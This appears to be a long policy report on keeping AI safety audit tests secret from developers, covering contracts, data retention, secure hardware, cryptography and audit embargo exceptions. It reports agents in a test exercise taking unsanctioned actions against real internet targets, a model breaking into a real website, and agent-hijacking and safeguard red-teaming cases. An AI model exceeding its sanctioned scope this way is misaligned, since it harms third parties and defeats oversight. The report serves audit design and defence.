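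Some organisations that own test data go further and refuse to run a private test without a guarantee about how the data will be handled. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, requires the company hosting the model to use private inputs and outputs only for the requested evaluation. The company may keep only the temporary logs that its service needs, and may not use the data for training, data mining or manual inspection. If it can't give an adequate guarantee, the private test should not go ahead. To protect the people whose data it contains, the benchmark also lets anyone who withdraws consent have their samples removed from later versions.

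Refusing is easier for the maker of a benchmark, who loses one row in a results table, than for an auditor whose client expects a report. An auditor could still report that the developer declined to give the guarantee, if the contract allowed it to describe the terms of access.

A few arrangements depend less on the developer's promise. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the US standards agency's planned evaluation programme, which will test models on data that other participants cannot access, under an agreement meant to ensure that nobody trains on it. Google DeepMind took part in a trial in which outside organisations tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on private questions (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The employees expect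 this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that customers could already use, so the trial doesn't show that developers would accept the same terms for their most capable unreleased models.

### What the law adds

Laws and official codes have so far dealt mainly with whether an audit happens and how much access the auditor gets. Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. MINT Research reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

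These duties don't by themselves stop an auditor from revealing what it will check, and they give developers more reason to want to know. In terms of Lazear's model, a published summary raises the penalty for failure, which encourages developers to improve their systems, but also to game the audit if they can find out what is in it. The developer will also commission the audit, so it will help negotiate the terms.

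A compliance audit mostly checks records against commitments. As with KPMG's workpapers, the most valuable leak may be the list of records the auditor plans to read. Guidelines about benchmark questions help little with this, so auditors in Illinois would do better to copy the accounting rule on locking files.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal information about it to full access to its internal workings. Evaluation time also varies. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Charnock and colleagues' longest time category exceeds 20 working days.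 More time makes a test more thorough but also gives the developer longer to act on a leak, so secrecy matters more as access improves.

The Code may restrict gaming indirectly. According to the International Network's guidance, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects the property being tested and not a flaw in the testing. A score that rose because the developer had seen the questions would not meet that requirement. An evaluator could cite the appendix when asking for secrecy, but would still have to decide for itself who may learn what, and when.

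Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate models itself, through a developer's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a draft rule that would extend this access to model weights, the machines that run the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It argues that some risks can't be found through the ordinary interface alone. The broader access could also protect the test, because the developer would never receive the questions if the Commission ran a copy of the model on its own machines.

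Anyone drafting an embargo would also need to check the current texts of New York's RAISE Act and two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, for disclosure duties, because a contract can't override a legal duty to report a danger or answer a regulator. OpenAI's third excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, as long as the recipient tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceeding.

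### Whose secrets the rules protect

In March 2025, Bucknall and colleagues argued that research on outside access had focused on developers' security and often overlooked evaluators' privacy. Most of the texts published since then fit that description.

| Text | Who is restricted | What they may not do | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | Auditor | Disclose OpenAI's information, its own work product or the contract's terms | After two years in one excerpt, later for trade secrets |
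| Frontier Model Forum's report | Auditor | Disclose or mishandle sensitive information | No date given |
| International Network's guidance | Auditor | Look at the evaluation set | When tuning is complete |
| SecureBio's principles | Auditor and developer | Auditor: share held-out items or solutions. Developer: train on the tests | No date given |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Developer | View, retain or train on inputs and outputs | When the auditor consents |
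| *GUIGuard-Bench*'s conditions | Company hosting the model | Keep, inspect or train on private test data | No date given |

Each organisation has mainly protected its own secrets. The rules that developers wrote bind auditors, and the strictest rules on test material come from organisations that own tests. Developers have more bargaining power because they control access to the model. An auditor may lose the audit if it rejects a confidentiality clause, while a developer that rejects SecureBio's conditions can often find another evaluator, unless a customer or regulator insists on SecureBio.

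Measures that protect the developer can also reveal what the auditor is investigating. To make deeper access safe, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, escorts for visitors, and logs of who opened which files and what they did with them. These are reasonable defences against theft, but if the developer keeps the log, it can see which records interested the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related concern that too much developer control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine the evaluators' independence.

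The imbalance may partly reflect who loses from a leak. If an auditor leaks a model's weights, the developer suffers a large and obvious loss and can sue. The auditor loses some months of work if test questions leak to the developer, but most of the harm falls on people who rely on the result and are not party to the contract. The auditor and developer have less reason to prevent that harm than those people do.

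The evidence for the imbalance comes from a few published texts, and developers may have accepted stricter terms in private. Google's trial shows that at least one large developer will agree not to see the questions under some conditions. Still, none of the restrictions in the table stops the developer from learning the test items, the selection of records and the provisional results before a stated end point. An auditor that wants this protection has to negotiate it for each contract, and should ask at the same time for permission to publish the clause.

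## Testing a model without showing the developer the test

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the auditor can't ask it a question without sending the question to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer's staff to read it, but as long as a readable copy exists, the auditor relies on them to obey. Technical measures can reduce that reliance, though each still requires the auditor to trust somebody.

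### The path of one question

Suppose the auditor with 150 virology questions sends question 37 to a model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs query its models. The auditor's computer encrypts the question before sending it, but the question is decrypted when it arrives. Software then checks the readable question for signs of misuse, and the model writes an answer. The table is based on OpenAI's published data policy for API customers as of November 2026.

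| Where a copy can remain | Normal terms | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Log for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | Not kept, with some exceptions |
| Stored answers in the Responses API, one way of querying the models | At least 30 days by default | Not kept |
| Temporary cache on the machine that runs the model | Up to 24 hours, encrypted | Up to 24 hours, encrypted |
| Uploaded files, batches of requests and OpenAI's own evaluation tool | Until deleted | Until deleted, because the setting doesn't cover these features |
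| Outside services that the model contacts | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer agrees, so the main risk to an audit is that someone reads a stored copy of the test. A stored copy can also leave the company. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats.

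The answer key normally stays with the auditor. But if the auditor uses another AI model to grade the answers, the company that hosts that model receives the question, the answer and the grading rules. If that company is also the developer under audit, it receives the whole test. Auditors can avoid this by grading on their own machines with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

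A model with web access can leak a test question by including part of it in a web search. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, leaves web search off for this reason.

### Zero data retention

With zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep questions or answers after processing a request. OpenAI also promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff can't review the content. OpenAI must approve each customer, who can then turn the setting on for a single project or for everything.

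The auditor has to take the developer's word that it deletes the test questions, because a server that secretly kept copies would return the same answers. Bucknall and colleagues doubted in 2025 that an outsider could verify such a policy.

The protection can also fail without any dishonesty. An auditor might upload all 150 questions as one batch to save money, but the setting doesn't cover batch uploads. OpenAI may also withdraw the setting from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep requests that its software flags as possible violations, and let staff read them. Questions about viruses are unusually likely to be flagged. An audit contract should therefore name the project, model and dates that the setting covers, and let the auditor stop testing if OpenAI sends a notice.

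Some developers don't normally offer zero data retention for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for a list of models that began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic wants to look for misuse visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may read those that Anthropic's software flags. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention for the Fable models in their own internal business applications. It isn't obvious that an audit of Anthropic would count as such an application.

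Both companies are now introducing systems that prevent their employees from accessing the stored copy. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer either stores the content itself or holds the encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk they find. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends warnings to the customer and doesn't require review by Anthropic's staff.

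An auditor using either system could keep the log of its own test. The developer's software would still process every question, and OpenAI would learn the subject of the test, though not its wording, from a run of warnings about biology. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August 2026 that nobody outside the company could yet check its claim that staff don't read the content. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, but the paper can't prove that the company's servers run the system as described.

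### ARC Prize's graded sets

ARC Prize assumes that some of its puzzles will leak and limits how many it exposes. It divides the puzzles in its ARC-AGI tests into three sets. Anyone can download the public set and practise on it. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to commercial models through their developers' APIs, under zero-data-retention agreements, and never sends the private set to an outside API. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, the semi-private and private sets each contain 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

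The private set gives the best protection but can't be used to test the models that most need an audit. ARC Prize uses it to pick the winners of a competition in which teams submit programs that run without internet access. ARC Prize notes in its 2025 rules that this excludes models such as GPT, o3 and Claude, which are available only through an API.

Each additional service that receives the semi-private set makes a leak more likely. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for models from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If each developer's model required a different service, and each service had a 1% chance of leaking the puzzles (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%.

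ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so models should score higher on them. If that advantage shrinks over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. This check stops working when scores approach the maximum, because the gap then shrinks for every model. Several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

When ARC Prize verifies an outside researcher's program, it also requires the two scores to be close. For ARC-AGI-2, they may differ by at most 3 percentage points, which is a strict limit for a set of 120 puzzles. If the puzzles were drawn at random and a program's true pass rate were 50%, the standard error on the semi-private set alone would be about 4.6 points, so roughly half of legitimate programs would exceed the limit by chance. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which probably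 reduces false alarms but can't eliminate them.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the 30-day retention rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. It now lists scores for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. Either Anthropic offered better terms for those two tests or ARC Prize ran them despite the retention rule. The refusal left the public with less information about a new model, and an auditor with a legal deadline might not be able to wait for better terms.

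Keeping puzzles secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The model worked out the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A safety auditor faces the same uncertainty if a developer has trained its model on thousands of its own virology questions, although some of that improvement may be real.

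### Moving the model to the tester

If the tester runs the model on its own machines, the developer never has to see the questions. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, for example, one organisation supplies a private dataset and a task to perform on it, and another supplies a model. NIST runs the model on the data in an isolated environment and publishes the score with a measure of its uncertainty.

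NIST (2026) launched the programme in July with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes the tests, which all combine images with text:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons (641 trials)
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials)
- recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials).

The only model NIST lists is an open-source example, so the launch doesn't show whether a company would hand over a secret model. None of the first three tests is a safety audit, though the design would allow one.

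Both sides have to trust NIST. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. The developer mainly fears theft of the weights. It could avoid that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting NIST connect to it, but then the test questions would again reach the developer.

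The tester also needs enough hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so just loading it would require at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The developer would also have to send the filters, instructions and tools it adds for customers, because a test of the weights alone would miss them.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' material, so that neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. They warn that developers may resist giving up control, and that the intermediary must be trustworthy and unbiased. An intermediary that depended on developers for its income would have a reason to favour them.

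### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Engineers call this area a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. An auditor and a developer could use one as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and grading rules.
2. The processor loads an agreed program into the protected area and signs a statement identifying it. This step is called remote attestation, and the signature depends on a secret key inside the chip.
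3. Both sides check that the statement matches the program they have inspected.
4. Each side sends its decryption key to the protected area.
5. The program decrypts the material, puts the questions to the model and encrypts the answers for the auditor.
6. The program sends the developer only what the contract allows, which could be nothing until the close, and then erases the material.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar sequence for companies that want to use another firm's model on private data. It adds that the protection must also cover the graphics processors, because large models run too slowly without them.

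Bucknall and colleagues describe an early pilot by Trask and colleagues from 2024, in which an evaluator ran a benchmark on a private model inside an enclave. The evaluator could not see the model's weights, but the developer still had to reveal the architecture, which it might want to hide. The pilot showed that the method can work for a fixed list of questions, but it did not cover open-ended red teaming.

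Apple, Google and Meta already use protected hardware to process some customers' requests, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. In a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, which suggests that a large developer can offer this secrecy for a small model.

The auditor no longer has to trust the developer's staff to delete anything, but must trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program. A flaw in the chip could expose both sides' secrets. A program with a hidden instruction to copy the questions would still have a valid signature, so someone competent has to read the code. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such systems give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems. After an update, for example, both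 sides would have to inspect the program again.

Metadata can also reveal a test, even when the requests are encrypted. The announcement of OpenPCC, a standard for private AI services, on the Cloud Security Alliance's website lists the timing of requests, payments and other metadata as possible leaks. If a known auditor's account sends 150 requests in one day, the developer can tell that testing has begun, even if it can't read them. An auditor could spread the requests over several weeks or send them through an intermediary that also carries ordinary traffic.

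Even with good hardware, the developer may see the test if it has to approve the auditor's code. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, proposes remote audits in its *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*. Auditors would write their methods using mock data, then run the approved methods on the real system and get answers without seeing the company's raw data. But Bucknall and colleagues note that an earlier proposal of this type required the model's owner to view and approve all the audit code. If that code contains the questions or grading rules, the developer sees the test, so the auditor should keep them in a separate encrypted file and submit only the code that reads it.

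### Computing on encrypted questions

Cryptography can in principle hide the questions and weights without special hardware. One method, secure multi-party computation, splits each number into random pieces and gives them to different computers. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 107 becomes 7. The auditor can split 7 into 93 and 14, and the developer can split 5 into 61 and 44. The first computer adds 93 and 61 to get 54, and the second adds 14 and 44 to get 58. The two results add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum of 7 and 5, even though neither computer has seen either original number.

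Addition is fast, but the computers have to exchange messages to multiply, and a language model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. PUMA, a system that Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, writing 500-token answers to 150 questions would take about 260 days. Newer methods may be faster, but the most capable models are probably much larger and often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The method also fails if the computers' operators secretly combine their pieces.

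Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer. The auditor encrypts the question, the developer runs the model on the encrypted question, and only the auditor can decrypt the answer. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and keep its key safe, but the calculations are again far slower than they would be on unencrypted data.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for using these proofs in audits and found that both assume the developer can see the whole audit. They also knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a company doesn't log the questions it receives. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore help an auditor confirm which model it tested, but they wouldn't keep the test secret from the developer.

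For now, protected hardware is the more realistic choice for a large model. Cryptographic computation might suit a small part of an audit, such as comparing a few encrypted questions with the developer's training data.

### Canary strings, retired items and access logs

An auditor can also prepare for a question leaking by putting a canary string, for instance 32 random characters from 0–9 and a–f, in every file of the test. A cooperative developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The auditor can later give a model the first 24 characters and ask for the last 8. A model that has never seen the string has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of guessing them, so a correct answer is very strong evidence of exposure.

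A wrong answer proves little, because the model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or someone may have removed the string before training. If the auditor gives each organisation that holds the test a different string, a correct answer also shows whose copy leaked.

It's harder to decide whether to include the string in the prompts during an audit. A model could learn that such strings appear only in tests, and behave more cautiously when it sees one. But if the auditor leaves the string out, the questions in the developer's logs will be unmarked, and the auditor won't be able to use the canary to detect training on them. The auditor should probably leave it out and rely on new questions to detect that training.

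Each time a question is used, it has another chance to leak, so auditors also need to retire questions. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year. An auditor with a bank of 600 questions that uses 150 new ones each time can run four audits. If it repeats 50 questions from the previous audit, it needs only 100 new ones after the first, so the bank lasts for five audits. The repeated questions help it compare the difficulty of successive tests, but they are the most likely to have leaked, so it should report their results separately. It can publish harmless questions when it retires them, which lets outsiders judge how good the test was, but virology questions that could help an attacker should stay secret.

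An access log records who opened a file and when. Anthropic says that it logs every human review of retained conversations, that reviewers cannot suppress or change these logs, and that eligible customers can receive logs of access to their data. An auditor should ask for entries as they occur, while it may still have time to replace exposed questions before testing ends. It should also log which of its own staff open the answer key. Neither log can show whether someone discussed the test in conversation or photographed a screen.

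### Which model answered

Keeping the questions secret is of little use if the auditor tests the wrong model. An auditor should use a dated version name, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, where one exists, because a developer can later point a general name to a newer version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

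But the developer controls which model answers when a tester requests one by name. Testers had this problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although Anthropic was not trying to deceive them. Anthropic's software checked each prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Through the API, flagged prompts were normally refused, but testers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them.

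The handling of flagged questions made a large difference to Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The first score describes a product made of two models, and the second describes Fable 5 alone with its filters on. Neither measures Fable 5's underlying ability in science. An auditor should decide beforehand which of these to measure, and record which model produced each answer.

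The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, filters, instructions and settings to show that customers use the same model that the auditor tested. The fingerprint should cover the filters because loosening one can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. An auditor with only API access can't calculate the fingerprint, but protected hardware could sign it during the audit and again when customers use the model, and anyone could then compare the two. Without such hardware, the auditor can send the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, although chance differences between them make this method less certain.

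### Committing to the test in advance

If the test is secret, the auditor could change the questions or the pass mark after seeing the results, and outsiders couldn't tell. A hash commitment lets the auditor prove later that it changed neither, without revealing them in advance.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. For the virology audit, the commitment would work like this.

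1. The auditor puts the 150 questions, the answer key, the grading rules and the pass mark in one file, F.
2. It generates a random value, r, of 256 bits.
3. It calculates C = SHA-256(r ‖ F), where ‖ means that F follows r directly.
4. Before testing, it publishes C somewhere it can't change later, such as a public register that records the date. It keeps r and F secret.
5. After the close, it gives r and F to a checker, who repeats the calculation. If the result is C, the file is the same one, down to the last comma.

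The random value r stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose the auditor committed to the pass mark alone, and the developer knew it was a failure rate between 0.1% and 10.0%, in steps of 0.1. Without r, the developer could calculate all 100 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. Including r means the developer would also have to guess a 256-bit number.

If the auditor wants to reuse the questions, it can show the file to a reviewer bound to secrecy instead of publishing it. It can also commit to each question separately, using a different random value for each, so that it can later reveal 10 retired questions to the public while keeping the other 140 secret. The 150 fingerprints take up less than 5 kilobytes.

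The developer could use the same method for its records by publishing a fingerprint of every incident report before the auditor chooses which to read. It then couldn't rewrite the chosen reports without detection. The developer might still lose or delete reports before the auditor asks for them, but the auditor could still read them if copies had been deposited with a third party.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the file existed when the auditor published C and hasn't changed since. The auditor may have started testing before then, so a checker should compare the publication date with the time of the first query in the developer's logs. An auditor could also commit to ten different tests and later reveal only the one whose result it liked. A register that allows one commitment per audit would prevent this. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the auditor sent these questions to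 the model or followed its grading rules, so the checker needs the transcripts to verify both.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file is unchanged, but the questions may still be bad or may have leaked. If an employee emailed all 150 to the developer the night before testing, the fingerprint would still match.

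## What must be shared before the audit closes

An embargo without exceptions could force an auditor to keep quiet about a danger to the public, or to test a model so badly that the results mean little. Auditors sometimes have good reasons to share information early, but they rarely need to share all of it. They can also limit what the developer can do with it before the audit closes.

### An urgent danger

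In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the vulnerabilities immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The product was already on the market, so waiting until the end of an audit to report them would have left customers exposed.

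A developer that receives such a warning learns what failed. If the auditor then tests the repaired version, the score improves because the developer fixed one known weakness, which is the patch-and-retest problem. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by continuing to test the version that failed. The developer repairs the product its customers use and keeps an unrepaired copy, with the old filters and settings, for the auditor. It can then make repairs as fast as it likes without changing the audit result. The audit report should give the unrepaired version's score and the date of the repair. The unrepaired copy is dangerous, so it should run only where outsiders can't reach it.

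The staff who repair the weakness need enough detail to reproduce it. They don't need the overall score, the other test items, or a list of the attacks that failed. If the warning reveals a test item, the auditor should replace that item before testing any later version.

The audit contract has to define "urgent", because almost any failure on a safety test could qualify and the developer would like to hear about all of them. A finding could reasonably count as urgent if someone outside the audit could be harmed before the audit closes. A flaw in an unreleased model that only the auditor can reach can usually wait. Auditors can also misjudge urgency. CAISI first thought that the product's security design made the two vulnerabilities useless to attackers, but later got around that design by combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent. An auditor in doubt should probably give the warning,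 since the score will still come from the unrepaired copy and silence could hurt users.

### Help with setting up the model

An auditor tests for dangerous capabilities to find out the most a model can do. If the auditor sets the model up badly, the score will be low and the model will look safer than it is. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators explains how much the score depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. The score also depends on the token budget. On exercises run by the UK's AISI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even the higher score is only a lower bound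 on what the model can do.

The developer usually knows best how to get strong performance from its model, so the auditor needs its advice. OpenAI gives evaluators this advice and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. But an engineer who helps with a failing task learns what the task was and that the model failed it. The developer also benefits from a low score on this kind of test, so it may give poor advice or leave out an important setting.

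The auditor can reduce the first risk by getting written advice before testing starts, when the developer has seen no items. If problems come up later, the two sides can discuss items used only for tuning, which don't count towards the score, or the auditor can describe a fault without revealing the content of the test. An engineer who hears that the model loses its notes after 200 steps can often help without learning what the notes were about.

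To check the advice, the auditor can run the tuning items with the developer's setup and with its own, and use whichever scores higher. This catches bad advice but not missing advice, because the auditor can't try a setting it doesn't know about. The developer could sign a statement that it has disclosed the strongest setup it knows. If the developer later publishes much higher scores for the same model on similar tasks, the auditor can ask why.

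### Repeated attack and repair

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately.

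AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers (software that detects harmful content) on particular weaknesses.

An embargo would have defeated the purpose of this work, which AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. AISI and CAISI have a similar arrangement with Anthropic, whose *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that each institute evaluated several successive versions of the company's safeguards.

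A certifying audit measures how good a system is, for readers who will rely on the answer. A repair test looks for weaknesses so that the developer can remove them. Giving the developer results before the audit closes corrupts a certifying audit, but a repair test exists to provide those results. Both are useful, but problems arise when a developer presents the outcome of a repair test as a certificate.

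OpenAI's account of the 2025 work comes close to this. It reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques. Developing one also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned them. This is meaningful evidence, especially since AISI had inside information and OpenAI had turned off its account bans for the testers.

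*ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the product's safeguards, objects that it is unclear how hard it is to find more vulnerabilities now that OpenAI has fixed the ones red-teamers found. AISI's description of how much effort the later attacks took partly answers this, but AISI was judging safeguards that its own reports had helped to shape. OpenAI also tested its monitoring on the universal attacks AISI had already found, so the results can't show how well the monitoring would handle a new one.

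A certifying audit that follows repairs therefore needs new test requests and testers who took no part in the repairs. Suppose the model's failure rate must be below 1%. If the model fails on none of 299 new requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it meets this limit, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 299 only about 5% of the time. This works only if the requests are drawn at random from the whole range the audit covers. A perfect score on the requests that guided the repairs doesn't provide this assurance, however many there were.

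One institute can run both kinds of test if it uses separate teams and separate items. In the repair test, it can tell the developer everything about its attacks but must not reveal anything about the items it is saving for certification. Each report should state which kind of test it describes.

### Correcting the draft

An auditor can get facts wrong, for example by describing a filter as active when the developer had switched it off, and often only the developer can notice the error. Brundage and colleagues propose a factual check with controls to keep the developer from influencing the conclusions. Unresolved disputes would go to a formal process such as arbitration, which should not significantly delay the audit.

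Even valid corrections can bias a result, because a developer has much more reason to look for mistakes that lowered its score than for those that raised it. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, but errors in the answer key cause the auditor to mark 10 correct answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as correct. The mistakes cancel out, leaving the score at the correct 70%. If the developer successfully challenges only the 10 that lowered its score, the score rises to 75%. To prevent this, the auditor should respond to each valid challenge by checking all the questions for the same kind of fault, including those marked correct.

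The developer can do most of its checking without seeing any results. While testing is still under way, the auditor can ask it to confirm the model version, the dates, the settings and a description of the safeguards. The auditor sends the findings only after it has finished testing and locked the scores. After that, the developer can still get the result changed by making a good argument, but not by issuing a patch.

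A developer may dispute a single grade, insisting that a response marked as dangerous was harmless, but it can't argue the point properly without seeing the question. An arbitrator bound to secrecy could read the question and the answer instead, and report only whether the grade should stand. An auditor should also keep the developer's right to correct facts separate from the right to approve publication, which some contracts give the developer.

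### Watching the test runs

AI agents can do real damage during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyberattack exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Almost all of them involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked it up. AISI then contained it within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and such monitoring could have caught the problem sooner.

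In a separate case, an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI (2026) responded to both incidents on 4 August by promising to review its approach to outside testing, including how it sets expectations for monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and procedures for reporting incidents. It did not specify who would watch the test runs.

OpenAI has a good reason to monitor test runs, because its model could be attacking third parties, often with some safeguards switched off for the test. But the transcript of a cyberattack exercise shows the simulated network, the routes the model tried and where it got stuck. A developer that reads the transcript to stop a dangerous run therefore also sees the test item and a provisional result, which an embargo would be meant to withhold.

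The developer could give the job to a separate team that can stop a run but doesn't work on the model. This is better than letting the model's engineers watch, but the team still works for the company under audit, and outsiders can't check what its members say to their colleagues. KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists shows how strong the pressure to pass on such information can be. Team members would also have to stay out of model development work for as long as the auditor kept using the items.

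Automated monitoring can solve more of the problem. Much of the danger depends on where the agent's actions go, and software at the edge of the test network can check each destination against a list of permitted ones without any information about the task. If a destination isn't on the list, the software can cut the connection and send the developer a short code meaning "run stopped, outside contact", which doesn't reveal which item the agent was working on.

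This doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permitted website. In a cyberattack exercise, harmful behaviour also looks much like the behaviour the test asks for, so a person sometimes has to read the transcript to tell them apart. Suppose a monitor had caught 9 of AISI's 10 bad runs and raised false alarms on 5% of the other 112 (both rates are invented). Someone would have had to read about 15 transcripts, an eighth of the total. But all 122 runs took place on just two simulated networks, so those transcripts would probably have revealed both networks.

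The reader should therefore work for the auditor or an independent body. The developer then has to trust the auditor to be vigilant, and AISI took about three days to notice the July activity. AISI is introducing tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. AISI also acknowledges that some of its tasks were misconfigured, so the people who watch a test should not be the ones who designed it. A small auditor may be unable to staff the monitoring around the clock, and could pay an independent monitor instead.

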